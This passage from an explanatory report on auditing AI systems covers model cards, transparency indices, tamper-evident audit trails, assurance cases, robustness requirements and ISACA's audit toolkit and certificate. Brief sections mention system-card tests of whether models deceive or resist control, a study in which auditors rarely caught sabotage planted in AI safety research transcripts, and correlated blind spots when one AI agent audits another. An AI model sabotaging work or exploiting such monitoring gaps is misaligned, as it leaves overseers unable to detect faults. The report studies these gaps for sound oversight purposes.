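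In the mapping stage, the auditors interview engineers and managers, because individually sensible decisions can cause problems when combined. They also begin a failure modes and effects analysis, a method from safety engineering that lists the ways a design could fail and the consequences. For the booths, the list includes failures involving customers who express emotion differently, such as some autistic people, and customers from cultures with different norms for smiling in photographs.

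The auditors then check that all the expected documents exist. The model card for the smile detector shows that someone could misuse it by treating a smile as proof of happiness. According to the datasheet, only about 22% of the faces in the training photographs belong to people over 46. If a document is missing, the auditors may require the product team to write it, or may write it themselves. Writing it themselves is convenient but awkward, because they would then be relying partly on their own work.

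In the testing stage, the auditors choose inputs likely to cause the failures on their list. They would test the child abuse tool with varied profiles to see whether it has learned to associate abuse with race or poverty. They rate each risk by its likelihood and severity. They find that the smile detector works less well for some under-represented groups, which puts the justice principle at risk.

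At the last stage, Company X could approve the photo booth after retraining the detector on more varied faces, turning off the smile trigger by default and telling customers how the booth handles their pictures. But it might suspend or cancel the child abuse tool. The auditors collect the paperwork in a design history file, a practice from the medical device industry, so that a later reader can reconstruct the main decisions, as they could from the version records and logs in an audit trail.

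### Why insiders, and what they cannot do

Raji and colleagues argue for internal auditing because employees can examine a product earlier than outsiders and with more access. Outsiders usually examine a product after its release, when it may already have harmed people. Often they can only submit inputs and study the outputs, while an employee can also see the training data and earlier versions of the model and can question the engineers. An employee can also recommend changes both to the product and to how the company develops its products.

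In Google's procedure, an audit "can inform" a decision to abandon a product, but the company's leaders make that decision and can overrule the auditors. "Closing the AI Accountability Gap" acknowledges that internal auditors share their employer's interests and warns that audits could become exercises in reputation management. It asks auditors to be mindful of these biases, which seems a weak remedy. The procedure gives them no right to stop a launch or to take their findings to a regulator. Under the 2011 guidance, by contrast, government examiners backed validators at US banks.

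Two co-authors, Timnit Gebru and Margaret Mitchell, later left Google in disputed circumstances. Gebru departed in December 2020 after a conflict over a research paper that criticised large language models. She said Google had fired her; Google said it had accepted her resignation. Google dismissed Mitchell in February 2021, citing violations of its code of conduct. The conflict over Gebru's paper shows that a company can fall out with its internal critics over technology it wants to use, but neither case involved a product audit, so neither is an example of an auditor being overruled.

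Another weakness is that a company auditing itself against its own principles also decides what they mean. Raji and colleagues note that critics find such principles vague. The principles don't specify how close the error rates of different groups must be before a model is acceptable, so the justice principle is an unreliable criterion. The procedure looks well suited to finding problems early, but it gives outsiders much less reason for confidence that the company has fixed them.

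### What developers write on their cards

Hugging Face, a website where anyone can share models and datasets, encourages developers to add a card to each model. In *What's documented in AI?*, Liang, Rajani and colleagues (2024) analysed all 74,970 models on the site on 1 October 2022. Only 32,111 (42.8%) had a card, but these models accounted for 90.5% of downloads. The researchers used keywords to detect which sections each card contained.

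Of the cards, 74.3% had a section on training, but only 17.4% had one on limitations, 15.4% on evaluation and 2.0% on environmental impact. Software had generated about 85% of the environmental sections. The cards of the 100 most downloaded models were more complete, with 39% covering limitations and 47% covering evaluation. Developers who reported test results tended to give them for the whole test set rather than by group, although Mitchell and colleagues had invented the card to report results by group. The sections that would be most useful to an auditor were therefore among the rarest, and a keyword search cannot be used to check whether their contents were true.

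The same researchers tested whether better cards attract users. One of them, a Hugging Face employee, wrote detailed cards for 42 popular models that had little or no documentation, working in two batches and taking about 40 minutes per card. The team compared average weekly downloads in the three weeks before the change with those in the three weeks after, and did the same for 92 similar models that got no new card. Downloads rose by 2.2% for the 26 models in the first batch, against 2.4% in the comparison group. They rose by 29.0% for the 16 models in the second batch, with a 95% interval from 10.6% to 47.5%, while the comparison group showed no significant change.

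Liang and colleagues suggest that the Thanksgiving holiday may have masked an effect in the first batch. This is not very convincing, because the holiday fell within three weeks of both uploads and the comparison models were exposed to it too. The experiment does not establish whether model cards increase downloads, and it did not measure whether people chose more suitable models, which matters more.

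Later studies are smaller. *AI Transparency Atlas* (2025) examined 100 Hugging Face cards and found that more than 90% described architecture, evaluation metrics and computing requirements, roughly 60% listed uses to avoid, and about 20% included anything on interpretability (how to explain the model's outputs). Cards seem to report evaluation far more often than in 2022, but the studies selected and classified cards differently, so the size of the change is unclear. *Model Cards Revisited* (2025) sets out to compare ten cards with AI ethics guidelines. It points out that three earlier studies, including one of documented ethical considerations, had not made this comparison.

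### System cards for large models

The developers of a smile detector could list its uses in a few lines, but a large language model can write code, discuss symptoms and operate other software, so no developer can test every use. OpenAI and Anthropic publish longer documents for such models, called system cards, which cover the model together with safeguards such as filters. OpenAI's card for GPT-4, from 2023, was an early example, and some later ones run to more than a hundred pages.

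The main tests have also changed. Mitchell's group wanted error rates by sex, age or skin type. System cards give more space to what a model could help someone do, such as make a biological weapon or break into computers, and to whether the model deceives people or resists control. Developers often compare the results with risk thresholds they set themselves. They may also publish additions after release, as OpenAI did when it added an addendum on sensitive conversations to its GPT-5 system card. The Free Systems website *Model Cards* condenses such documents into trading cards so that readers can compare models and look for gaps in the reporting.

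A system card can contain many more measurements than the 2019 model card for a smile detector, but an outsider may be able to repeat fewer of them. The smile detector was tested on public photographs, whereas a company has good reason to keep test questions about biological weapons private. Companies also have a reason to withhold other test questions, because a model that trains on published ones may score well without being more capable.

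The broadest measurements come from the Foundation Model Transparency Index, which scores what developers disclose about their flagship foundation models, the large models on which other products are built. Its latest edition, *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025), scored 13 companies on 100 yes-or-no indicators. Two researchers scored each indicator separately and agreed in 89.4% of cases, and the companies could then contest the results. The Index covers all public disclosures, not just system cards, and a company gets a point for disclosing information even if outsiders cannot verify it.

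Twelve of the 13 companies published results on their models' capabilities, but only AI21 Labs and IBM released the code and prompts needed to reproduce them. Four published risk evaluations on release, and only IBM's were reproducible. No company adequately disclosed how far its test questions overlapped with its training data, the same gap that weakened the resume vendor's card. Wan and colleagues also found that many model cards and technical reports omit basic facts such as the model's size and architecture, although the original model card had a place for them in its first section.

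### Whether transparency is falling

The average score rose from 37 in 2023 to 58 in 2024, then fell to 41 in 2025. The 2025 score is not directly comparable with the earlier ones, because the researchers made many indicators stricter and kept only nine of the 100 unchanged. The 2025 edition was the first to update the original criteria (Stanford University, 2025).

The set of companies also changed. Four newcomers, DeepSeek, Alibaba, xAI and Midjourney, averaged 21.5 points, while the nine companies also in the 2024 edition averaged about 49. Among those nine, Meta lost 29 points and Mistral lost 37, while IBM and Writer gained. IBM's 95 was the highest score so far. Companies' effort also affects their scores, since they gained almost ten points on average by responding to their initial results.

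Evidence that does not depend on the scoring also points to a decline. Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025), the project's own summary, reports that 30% of the companies it approached agreed to submit a report, down from 74% the year before. AI21 Labs disclosed the computing power, energy and carbon emissions behind its model in 2024 but not in 2025. Transparency has therefore probably fallen at several large developers, though by less than the 17-point drop suggests.

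Training data remain the weakest area. Companies averaged 15% on indicators such as the data's size, languages and subject matter, and eight scored zero. Wan and colleagues suggest that copyright lawsuits discourage disclosure. IBM earned every point on data and computing power, so full disclosure is possible. But IBM put its model's total cost at only about $10 million, and it may have had less to protect than the developers of the largest models. Releasing a model for anyone to download doesn't solve the problem either. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) examined sixteen notable open releases and found none that included the account of training data required by the Open Source Initiative's definition.

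In *AI leaders say they want to be transparent*, Ritchie (December 2026) asked companies to start by disclosing one figure they already know, the amount of computing power used to train each model. Only IBM and Writer disclosed it in the 2025 Index. EU law now requires some documents, including technical documentation and a public summary of training data.

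## Tracing a disputed decision: audit trails and assurance cases

A model card describes a version of a model, but people who complain usually want an explanation of one decision. To explain it, an organisation needs an audit trail, which is a set of linked, time-stamped records that let a later reader reconstruct which model, data and approval a result depended on. An assurance case addresses the broader question of whether the model was good enough to make such decisions. It is a structured argument that links a claim about a system to the evidence for it, step by step.

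In a hypothetical example, a nurse called Ruth applies for a $9,000 used-car loan on 14 March 2025, using an app at a car dealer. Version 5 of the bank's model rejects her application. By the time she disputes the decision in April 2026, the bank has retrained the model three times and is using version 8. Running her application through version 8 would show what the bank would decide today, but it wouldn't explain the original refusal.

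### The records behind one refusal

| Record | Entry for Ruth's application | What the bank loses without it |
|---|---|---|
| Model version and hash | Version 5, with a digital fingerprint of the model file | It can't tell which model to run, or whether the stored file has changed |
| Training data snapshot | 60,000 past loans as they stood in December 2024 | It can rerun the model but can't examine what the model learned from |
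| Code commit | Identifier of the exact program code in use that day | It can't repeat how the program prepared her data for the model |
| Settings | Refuse if the predicted risk of default is above 10%; training settings | It can't explain why her score led to a refusal |
| Input as received | "Income: 3,900", other answers, and that day's credit bureau file | It can't tell an error in the application from an error in its own program |
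| Output | 11.8% risk of default | It can't check that a rerun matches the original |
| Human override | None; a loan officer confirmed the refusal | It can't tell whether the model or a person had the last word |
| Approval | Head of lending approved version 5 for used-car loans in January 2025 | It can't show who allowed this use, or on what terms |

The bank first checks that its stored copy of version 5 matches the fingerprint in the log. It restores the old code and settings, enters the application as it arrived and gets 11.8% again, so the reconstruction is probably faithful. It then steps through the code and finds that its program read Ruth's $3,900 a month as $3,900 a year, because an update to the dealer's app that week had switched the income field from annual to monthly. With her real annual income of $46,800, version 5 gives a risk of 7.2%, which is below the cut-off.

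If the bank had kept only the cleaned data, the log would contain an annual income of $3,900 and the refusal would look reasonable. If it had lost the model file, it would need the snapshot, code and settings to try training version 5 again. Even then, training on parallel hardware often gives slightly different numbers each time, and a small difference can move an applicant across the 10% line.

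The review *AI-Driven Scientific Computing Workflows* (2026) has a similar list of what to record about decisions that models make during scientific computing, including the state of the data preparation and the rule that turned the model's output into an action. Such records make up a result's provenance, meaning where it came from and what happened to it on the way. *Verifying Machine Learning Interpretability Requirements through Provenance* (2026) separates data provenance from model provenance, which should cover the model's architecture, settings, training environment and later changes.

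Engineers' tools already record much of what an audit trail needs, but they often leave out who approved a change and why. Ojewale, Suresh and Venkatasubramanian (2026), in *Audit Trails for Accountability in Large Language Models*, therefore put approvals, waivers and formal statements of compliance in the same log as training runs and software releases. In one of their scenarios, a bank's chatbot recommends an unsuitable mortgage. Months later, investigators need the chatbot's version, instructions and approvals, but these are scattered across tracking tools, configuration files and emails.

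*Monitoring and Observability of Machine Learning Systems* (2025) found that practitioners usually had version and configuration records, but that these were separate from the alerts used to detect problems. *Operationally Audit-Ready Dual-Flow Compliance Pipelines for Conformance Matrices* (2026) likewise attributes failed audit preparation more to broken links between requirements, controls and evidence than to missing documents. In Ruth's case, a shared application number has to connect her form, the score and the officer's decision, and a version number has to connect the score to the approval.

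### Making records hard to alter

The fingerprint in the table is a cryptographic hash. A hash function such as SHA-256 turns a file of any size into a string of 256 bits. The same file always gives the same string, changing one character gives a very different one, and nobody knows a practical way to construct a second file with the same string.

Hashes can also protect the order of a log. In the software that Ojewale and colleagues built to demonstrate their design, each entry's hash covers its contents and the previous entry's hash. If an employee later changes Ruth's score from 11.8% to 14%, the hash of that entry no longer matches the copy in the next entry, so anyone who recalculates the chain can see where it breaks.

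An employee who controls the whole log could change an entry and recalculate every later hash, or delete the newest entries, and the remaining chain would still be consistent. To prevent this, the bank can regularly deposit the latest hash with an outside timestamping service. It can also use append-only storage, which accepts new entries but no edits, so staff have to correct mistakes by adding entries. Digital signatures show who wrote each entry. The head of lending signs the approval with a secret key, and others can verify the signature without having the key, though anyone who stole the key could sign too.

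*Atlas* (2025), a framework for tracking models from data preparation to use, combines signed records with a Merkle tree, which hashes entries in pairs, then hashes the results in pairs, until one hash remains. If the log held a million entries, the bank would need to supply only about 20 other hashes to prove that Ruth's entry belonged to it, so an auditor could check her entry without receiving everyone else's.

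### Why an unaltered log can still mislead

These methods can show that nobody has changed an entry since it was written, but not that the entry was true or that the log is complete. If the head of lending signs the approval without reading the test report, the log will still contain a valid signature.

Omissions are harder to notice. *Evaluating Governed LLM-Driven ML Experimentation* (Wong, 2026) compared two ways of recording 50 trials by an automated system that ran machine learning experiments. A log that recorded only successful trials omitted 43 of them, while a log kept by a separate control program included all 50. The control program creates a marker before each trial starts, so there is a record even of trials that crash. If the developers of version 5 had tried 50 models and recorded only the best, an auditor would not know that its good test result might be partly due to luck.

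A bank can number each application on arrival, before the model runs, so that a decision missing from the log leaves a gap in the numbers. The auditor can also compare the log with a source that the model's operators don't control, such as the count of refusal letters posted.

Links between records need their own check. *XScientist* (2026) describes tests on packages of research records in which some links ran in a circle or led nowhere. These packages passed the hash checks because the code and results were intact, but they failed a check of their structure. A similar fault at a bank would be an approval that refers to a test report nobody wrote. Ojewale and colleagues suggest automatic rules for cases like this, such as requiring an approval before every release. *Operationalizing Responsible AI in MLOps and ML Production* (2026), a literature review, describes systems that store the relationships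 between datasets, models and human decisions in a form that auditors can query.

Even a complete and accurate audit trail establishes only the order of events, not their causes. The log shows that the dealer's app changed before the refusal. The bank established that the change mattered by rerunning version 5 with the correct income.

### Storage, privacy and trade secrets

The Alan Turing Institute's *Model Development Audit Trails* warns that a comprehensive trail can take up terabytes, slow down development and require expertise to interpret. The size depends heavily on the system. If Ruth's bank receives 400,000 applications a year and stores 20 kilobytes for each, it needs only 8 gigabytes a year, plus space for the training data. A developer of self-driving cars that keeps camera footage will need far more.

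Privacy is probably the harder problem for a lender. Ojewale and colleagues advise keeping personal content out of logs where possible and recording who reads the logs. But the bank could not have found the fault without Ruth's original answers. A reasonable compromise is to keep applications in a separate store with tighter access and put only their hashes in the permanent log. If the bank later deletes an application, the chain stays valid, but nobody can rebuild the decision.

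Hashing alone doesn't make personal data anonymous. A century contains only about 36,500 possible dates of birth, and a computer can hash them all in well under a second to find the one that matches a stored hash. Adding a secret random value before hashing prevents this.

When an outside vendor supplies the model, its log may contain trade secrets. Ojewale and colleagues propose that the vendor publish a signed reference to the log that gives the model's version and hash but not the log's contents. If the vendor later has to open its files, an auditor can use the reference to confirm that they are the originals. Until then, the auditor cannot use it to judge the quality of the training data.

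Some organisations will have to bear part of these costs anyway, since EU law requires high-risk AI systems to log events automatically.

### Whether trails help auditors find faults

The most direct test comes from AI systems that do research and write papers about it. In *The More You Automate, the Less You See*, Luo, Kasirzadeh and Shah (2025) asked a language model to look for four kinds of fault in such research, including training on the test data and reporting only the best results. For each kind, they assembled 200 examples, half of them faulty. The model was right 51% of the time, about the same as guessing, when it had only the finished paper, and 74% of the time when it also had the logs and code.

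That is a substantial improvement, but the model received the logs and code together, so the experiment doesn't isolate the value of the logs. The researchers also planted some of the faults and edited the logs to match, so those logs recorded the faults accurately. The model also still flagged 30% of the sound projects. If only 5% of projects were faulty, about one in eight flagged projects would have a fault.

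*Beyond Memory* (2026) reports one case in which a research project had counted replies such as "not visible on this page" as successful answers. Because the project had saved every reply, its members could find the affected results without repeating the experiments.

Evidence about people is less encouraging. In *Auditors Struggle to Catch Sabotage In End-to-End Transcripts of AI Safety Research* (Shenoy, Zang and colleagues, 2026), 25 human auditors with full logs of the research fully identified planted faults in only 17% of cases. No study from 2025 or 2026 appears to have given human auditors the same disputed decisions with and without an audit trail, and Ojewale and colleagues call for research on how auditors use such records. The case for trails in lending therefore rests mainly on some questions being unanswerable without them, such as which version refused Ruth.

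### Building an assurance case

Finding the fault in one decision doesn't show whether version 5 was fit to decide applications at all. Safety engineers developed assurance cases to answer questions of this kind. After a fire on the Piper Alpha oil platform killed 167 people in 1988, Britain began requiring operators of offshore installations to submit a "safety case", which is an assurance case about safety.

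Suppose the bank had written an assurance case for its loan model. Its top claim is that version 5 is accurate enough to decide used-car loan applications in 2025. Four sub-claims support it. The last column lists possible defeaters, which are reasons to doubt a claim or the argument for it.

| Sub-claim | Evidence | Possible defeater |
|---|---|---|
| For the bank's borrowers, predicted and actual default rates differ by at most one percentage point | Test on 8,000 past loans: 4.0% predicted, 4.2% actual | The tested borrowers differ from current ones |
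| The program passes each application to the model correctly | Staff traced 500 applications by hand | An application form has changed since |
| Only the approved version makes decisions | Daily check of the installed model's hash | Someone has switched off the check |
| Loan officers catch obvious mistakes | Officers overrode 3% of refusals | Officers confirm most results without reading the file |

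The argument is the reasoning for why these sub-claims together support the top one. The accuracy test is relevant only if the bank runs the model it tested and gives it correct data, and the officers are meant to catch what the other measures miss. Writing this down makes gaps easier to find. For instance, a 3% override rate shows that officers sometimes disagree with the model, but not that they disagree in the right cases.

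Ruth's complaint weakens the assurance case because her misread income is a counterexample to the second sub-claim, and the officer who confirmed the refusal did not question an income of $3,900 a year. One counterexample doesn't show how common such mistakes are, so the bank would have to check other applications that arrived after the app's update.

### Breaking it with the wrong population

The accuracy test, which looks like the strongest evidence in the table, used data from 8,000 loans. The provenance record for that data shows that all of them went to existing customers who applied at a branch. The bank began accepting applications through dealers in February 2025, and most of those applicants, like Ruth, had never banked with it.

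The test result is still correct, but it no longer justifies the sub-claim, because accuracy for branch customers is weak evidence of accuracy for strangers at a car dealer. The bank doesn't yet know whether the model is wrong about dealer customers, but it has no good reason to believe the model is right.

The bank can now check the sub-claim against the 1,000 loans it made through dealers in February 2025, before the faulty update, and has followed for twelve months. Version 5 predicted that 50 of them (5%) would default, but 90 (9%) did. Branch loans from the same month defaulted at about the predicted rate, so a bad economy is an unlikely explanation. The sub-claim is false for dealer customers, so the top claim fails too. The bank could narrow the top claim to branch customers, but then it would have no case for using version 5 on Ruth's application.

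The bank misread her income, and her corrected risk of 7.2% is below the cut-off. But that figure comes from a model that predicts too few defaults among people who apply as she did. If the model underestimates her risk by the same factor as the group's (90/50, or 1.8), her risk is about 13%, and the bank would have refused her anyway. Nobody can tell whether the factor applies to her. The bank can admit that it misread her income, but it needs a person, or a model tested on dealer customers, to decide the application again.

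People who write an assurance case usually want it to succeed, and may stop looking for defeaters too early. In 2006 a British Nimrod patrol aircraft that had a safety case caught fire over Afghanistan, killing all 14 people on board. Charles Haddon-Cave's official 2009 review found that the people preparing the case had assumed the aircraft was safe anyway and had missed serious hazards. It therefore helps to have someone who did not write the case look for defeaters.

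### What evidence a robustness audit needs

Robustness is a system's ability to keep behaving acceptably when its inputs or operating conditions change, as they did when the bank opened to dealers. In *Actionable Meta-Requirements for AI Robustness Auditing* (October 2026), Owotogbe, Nasiri and colleagues set out what any framework for auditing robustness should require. They screened 2,890 publications, kept 74 and drew 43 requirements from them. In July and August they asked practitioners to rate each requirement from 1 to 5 and comment.

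The researchers invited 1,720 people found through GitHub and LinkedIn to take a survey, and kept 128 of the 143 responses. Few of the respondents were experienced auditors. Only 42 had taken part in auditing or assessing AI robustness, 57% were aged 18 to 24, and 40% had less than a year's experience of such work. Deloitte, which sells audit services, helped fund the research but had no role in its design or analysis.

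Under these requirements, an audit starts with a specific claim that names the system, the behaviour expected of it, the conditions and the acceptable result. The evidence then has to fit that claim:

- The data must cover the relevant people and conditions, with enough cases of each (86% of respondents agreed).
- Records must show where the data came from, how staff labelled and processed them, and which version the auditors used (81%).
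- Logs must contain the inputs, outputs, model versions, settings and failures needed to investigate a problem (84%).
- The report must state the methods, findings and limits of the conclusion (87%).

Two respondents pointed out that the list left out components controlled by other organisations, so the researchers added a 44th requirement to cover them. This requirement would apply to the dealer's app.

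Agreement ranged only from 72% to 88% across the 43 requirements. Respondents rated each one separately and never had to choose between them, so the ratings are weak evidence of priorities. Owotogbe and colleagues acknowledge that the survey also does not show that audits which follow the requirements find more faults. They propose comparing audits of the same system with and without the requirements.

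They recommend that standards bodies set common rules for substantiating a claim, including how to define it, what minimum evidence it needs, and what auditors must disclose about their access. The choice of test and threshold would depend on the system, and auditors would have to justify it. One reason is that a result under one kind of change doesn't carry over to another, so an image classifier that handles grainy pictures may still fail in fog. Acceptable error rates also differ between fields. Of the respondents, 83% wanted standardised measures, but several asked for flexibility in applying them.

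A fixed threshold would not have helped Ruth's bank, although outsiders can easily compare results against one, and flexibility lets an organisation choose a test it expects to pass. Version 5 comfortably met the limit of one percentage point because the limit did not stop the bank from testing only branch customers. A rule that the test data must match current applicants would have given an auditor grounds to object as soon as the bank started taking applications from dealers.

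## ISACA and the internal audit profession

Large organisations employ people to audit their computer systems, and many of these auditors now have to audit machine learning models too. Their professional association is ISACA, which began in 1969 as the EDP (electronic data processing) Auditors Association. ISACA has more than 185,000 members, some of whom work in security, risk or privacy rather than audit. Its best-known qualification is Certified Information Systems Auditor (CISA).

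An information systems auditor usually starts from a risk, such as an engineer releasing a faulty program. The auditor looks for the control that should prevent this, tests it, and reports any failures to managers and the board.

ISACA's *Auditing Artificial Intelligence* (2018) reported that there was no mature framework for auditing AI and almost no widely adopted precedents. ISACA has since published a list of controls for AI systems and introduced an exam for the people who test them.

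### The AI audit toolkit

The Artificial Intelligence Audit Toolkit is a set of spreadsheets that ISACA calls a "library of AI controls derived from select control frameworks and law". It costs $49, or $25 for members. According to ISACA's *A Toolkit to Facilitate AI Governance*, the controls come from two general security standards (NIST 800-53 and ISO 27001), the EU AI Act, Singapore's model framework for AI governance, and two catalogues of attacks on AI systems. ISACA also linked the controls to six aspects of explaining an AI decision, such as responsibility and fairness, taken from the UK data protection regulator. The regulator has its own audit toolkit.

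For each control, the toolkit suggests evidence to request and a way to assess it. ISACA intends the toolkit for all three "lines of defence", a common way of dividing responsibility for risk. Staff who build and run a system are the first line, and can use the suggested evidence to see which records to keep. Risk and compliance staff are the second line, and can use the controls to write policies. Internal auditors are the third line, and test whether the controls work.

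Suppose the vendor of the resume-screening model now adapts it for several hundred employers and makes 1,200 changes a year to the adapted models. The vendor's internal auditor chooses a control on how changes are approved. The wording here is illustrative.

| Step | The auditor's working paper |
|---|---|
| Risk | An engineer releases a change that makes the scores worse |
| Control | The model's owner approves every change in writing before release |
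| Evidence requested | List of changes, approval records, release procedure and software settings |
| Test of design | Could an engineer release a change without the owner's approval? |
| Test of operation | For 60 randomly chosen changes, compare the approval with the release record |
| Result | All 60 have a valid approval, but the release software accepts an engineer's own approval at weekends |

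Internal auditors often write up a finding in five parts. Here the criterion is that the owner approves every change, and the condition is that the software allows an exception. The cause is a setting that the vendor added for emergencies. The possible consequence is that an unreviewed change reaches hundreds of employers, and the recommended correction is to require a second person's approval at weekends. None of the 60 changes had used this exception, so the auditor would report a weakness in the control's design but no failure in its operation.

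The standards committee of ISACA's Tokyo chapter reviewed the toolkit in detail in *AI ガバナンスに関する情報提供* (2025), a briefing on AI governance. The committee praised the concrete suggestions for evidence and the links to American and European frameworks, but found that auditors need considerable time to choose from the very large number of items and that some of the wording is abstract. It also noted that the toolkit assumes an organisation develops and manages the whole AI system itself, so it may be hard to apply to a product that only calls an outside company's model.

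The Tokyo committee's most important criticism is that the toolkit has no clear pass or fail criteria, so each organisation has to define its own. An auditor can use it to decide what to examine, but still needs to find out what standard the system must meet. ISACA's *Audit and Assurance Guidance for the NIST Cybersecurity Framework 2.0*, which announced the toolkit, acknowledged that auditors had no single standard method for AI.

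### What 60 approvals establish

The auditor examined 60 of the vendor's 1,200 changes. If a fraction p of all changes lacked a valid approval, the chance that 60 randomly chosen changes would all have one is (1 − p)^60. The auditor finds the value of p at which this chance falls to 5%:

(1 − p)^60 = 0.05, so p = 1 − 0.05^(1/60) ≈ 0.049

With 95% confidence, the failure rate is therefore below about 4.9%, meaning that any higher rate would produce a clean sample less than one time in twenty. The formula assumes a very large population, so with only 1,200 changes the exact limit is slightly lower. Dividing 3 by the sample size gives a quick estimate, which here is 5%.

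Even though all 60 sampled changes passed, the upper limit of 4.9% would mean about 58 unapproved changes in the year. If 24 changes (2%) lacked approval, a sample of 60 would include none of them nearly 30% of the time. If the auditor had found one failure, the upper limit would have risen to about 7.7%.

Auditors are supposed to decide beforehand what failure rate they could tolerate. Sixty clean results are just enough for a limit of 5%, while a limit of 2% would require about 150. The right limit depends on how much damage one bad change can do, and 5% seems high for a model that screens applicants at hundreds of employers.

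The calculation also depends on whether the list the auditor samples from is complete. Suppose engineers released another 150 changes from their own computers, without approval and without adding them to the list. The auditor could check all 1,200 listed changes and find nothing wrong, although 150 of the 1,350 actual changes, or 11%, broke the rule.

This arithmetic doesn't measure the quality of the models. All 1,200 approvals could be genuine in a year when most of the models got worse. If a change in May doubled the share of suitable women over 50 whom the model missed, and the owner approved it after reading a test report that gave only the average for all applicants, the auditor would still count that change as a success.

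For the same 60 changes, the auditor could test the models by running the old and new versions on the same resumes and comparing how many suitable applicants each version missed in each group. This requires test data, technical skill and a limit on how much worse a model may become. The approval test probably appeals to auditors largely because it requires none of these.

### Checking every change with AI

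Some audit departments now use AI agents to test controls continuously on every record instead of a sample (Ghanem and Al-Bander, 2026, *Who Audits Whom, on What Substrate, with What Evidence?*). An agent could read all 1,200 approvals and the test reports behind them. This would remove the sampling error, but an agent can misread a report, and it may misread the same reports as the AI system it is auditing.

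Suppose the vendor uses one agent to review test reports before release and the auditor uses another to check them afterwards, and each misses a flawed report with probability p = 0.2. If their mistakes are independent, both miss the same report 4% of the time. If the mistakes have a correlation of ρ, the probability is

p² + ρp(1 − p)

It rises to 12% with ρ = 0.5 and to 20% with ρ = 1, at which point the second agent adds nothing. Ghanem and Al-Bander expect a high correlation when the agents share a model family, tools or safeguards.

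Adding agents doesn't help much. If every pair has a correlation of ρ, then n agents are equivalent to only n/(1 + (n − 1)ρ) independent ones. At ρ = 0.5, nine agents are equivalent to 1.8 independent ones, and adding more can never bring the total above two. A person who repeats some of the important checks, or an agent built on a different model, should help more than another copy.

Ghanem and Al-Bander also calculate that a conventional internal audit of an AI agent, with a human team, a second agent and the provider's logs, would reveal only 5.9% of the faults it could in principle detect. The figure is an estimate, not a measurement, and it depends heavily on their assumptions that 90% of a same-family auditing agent's misses share a cause with the audited agent's, and that an internal team has a 60% chance of reporting what it finds.

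### Guidance from two other bodies

The Institute of Internal Auditors (IIA) represents internal auditors, many of whom do not specialise in computer systems. It published an AI auditing framework in 2017 and revised it in 2024. The revised version has three parts, covering governance (the board's oversight), management (the people who run AI systems and manage their risks) and internal audit. It encourages auditors to begin by finding out where the organisation uses AI, and to advise managers as well as test their work. The framework is a sensible starting point for an audit department that has never examined a model, but auditors still have to design most of the tests themselves.

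The Cloud Security Alliance, an industry association that publishes security controls for cloud services, goes into more technical detail. In June 2026 it issued separate guidelines for different roles. *AICMv1.1 Auditing Guidelines for Model Providers (MP)* (2026) applies to companies that develop and distribute models, and *AICMv1.1 Auditing Guidelines for AI Customers (AIC)* (2026) applies to organisations that use AI services from others. This division avoids the difficulty the Tokyo committee had with ISACA's toolkit, since a company that buys its AI can start from controls meant for buyers.

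One control in the guidelines for model providers requires "secure, standardized, and compliant application deployment". Among other things, the auditor verifies that the provider documents its model deployment approvals and assigns them by role. The resume vendor's auditor tested a similar control.

Another control covers the whole development process. The auditor obtains a complete inventory of the models that the provider developed or modified during the period, and compares it with training logs, stored model designs and release systems before picking a sample. This comparison could well have exposed the resume vendor's 150 unlisted changes.

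The auditor confirms that the provider tested each sampled model against attacks, evaluated privacy and assessed bias before release. This step establishes that a bias assessment took place, but it does not define an acceptable result. A separate control requires the provider to have acceptance criteria for new versions, but the provider sets the threshold.

| | ISACA toolkit | IIA framework | Cloud Security Alliance guidelines |
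|---|---|---|---|
| Main users | Information systems auditors, risk staff and system owners | Internal auditors of any background | Auditors of AI providers and customers |
| Form | Spreadsheets of controls, evidence and assessment methods | Guidance on governance, management and internal audit | Controls with numbered audit steps for each role |
| Most useful for | Connecting a control to laws and standards | Planning a first audit and advising the board | Testing records of how a company builds and releases models |
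| Still to decide | What counts as a pass | The detailed tests and what counts as a pass | What test results are acceptable |

An auditor could reasonably use the IIA framework for planning, ISACA's toolkit for choosing controls, and the Cloud Security Alliance's steps for testing. The auditor would still need a limit on error rates from another source, such as a law, a contract or the organisation's own policy.

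### The Advanced in AI Audit certificate

In May 2025 ISACA launched a certificate for individual auditors, Advanced in AI Audit (AAIA). ISACA's *What is covered on the AAIA exam?* gives three subject areas:

- AI governance and risk (33%), including policies, privacy and regulation.
- AI operations (46%), including data, change management, supervision, testing techniques, security threats and incidents.
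- AI auditing tools and techniques (21%), including sampling, evidence and reports, as well as the use of AI in the auditor's own work.

According to ISACA's 2025 candidate guide, the exam has 90 multiple-choice questions and lasts two and a half hours. The pass mark is 450 on a scale from 200 to 800. Registration costs $459 for members and $599 for others, and applying for the certificate after passing costs another $50. Candidates can take the exam up to four times in twelve months and pay each time. They may not bring a calculator, so the exam is unlikely to require calculations such as a confidence limit for 60 approvals.

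A multiple-choice exam can test whether an auditor knows what to ask for. ISACA's *Free AAIA Practice Quiz*, for instance, has a question on the most important component of a change management programme for overseeing data transformations in AI systems. This format is less suited to testing whether an auditor can inspect a model's test data and find that half of it came from the training set.

At launch, candidates needed an active CISA, the IIA's Certified Internal Auditor qualification or a US accounting licence (CPA). In July 2025 ISACA added six accounting qualifications: two from the Association of Chartered Certified Accountants, two from CPA Australia, and one each from Canada and Japan. ISACA has since admitted chartered accountants from England and Wales and from Australia and New Zealand, along with accountants from Hong Kong and Nigeria. Everyone except CISA holders must also work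 in IT audit or IT advice.

In a May 2025 brochure, ISACA also asked for "some technical experience with AI systems", but the current list of requirements doesn't include this. Holders renew the certificate every three years through continuing education, without another exam, according to the *Certification* entry in O*NET OnLine, the US government's database of occupations.

ISACA does not appear to have published how many people hold the certificate. In October 2026, its chief global strategy officer, Chris Dimitriadis, called the uptake of its AI training positive (Maundrill, 2026, *AI Training Critical as Governance Challenges Grow*), but this is hard to evaluate without a number. It is also unclear whether certified auditors find more faults than other auditors, which would be a better measure of the certificate's value than sales.

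ISACA has added certificates in AI security management and AI risk, and plans one in AI governance for early 2027. The AI risk certificate, described in ISACA's *New AAIR credential equips IT risk professionals*, is open to holders of any of 25 qualifications, according to Compare the Cloud's *ISACA launches Advanced in AI Risk credential*. At ISACA's conference in Munich, Shepherd (2026) found that the organization is updating its certificates and training faster because of AI (*Inside ISACA's race to help its members stay current*). ISACA needs these faster updates because the published AAIA syllabus dates from June 2025.

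### Auditors who learn AI, or AI experts who learn auditing

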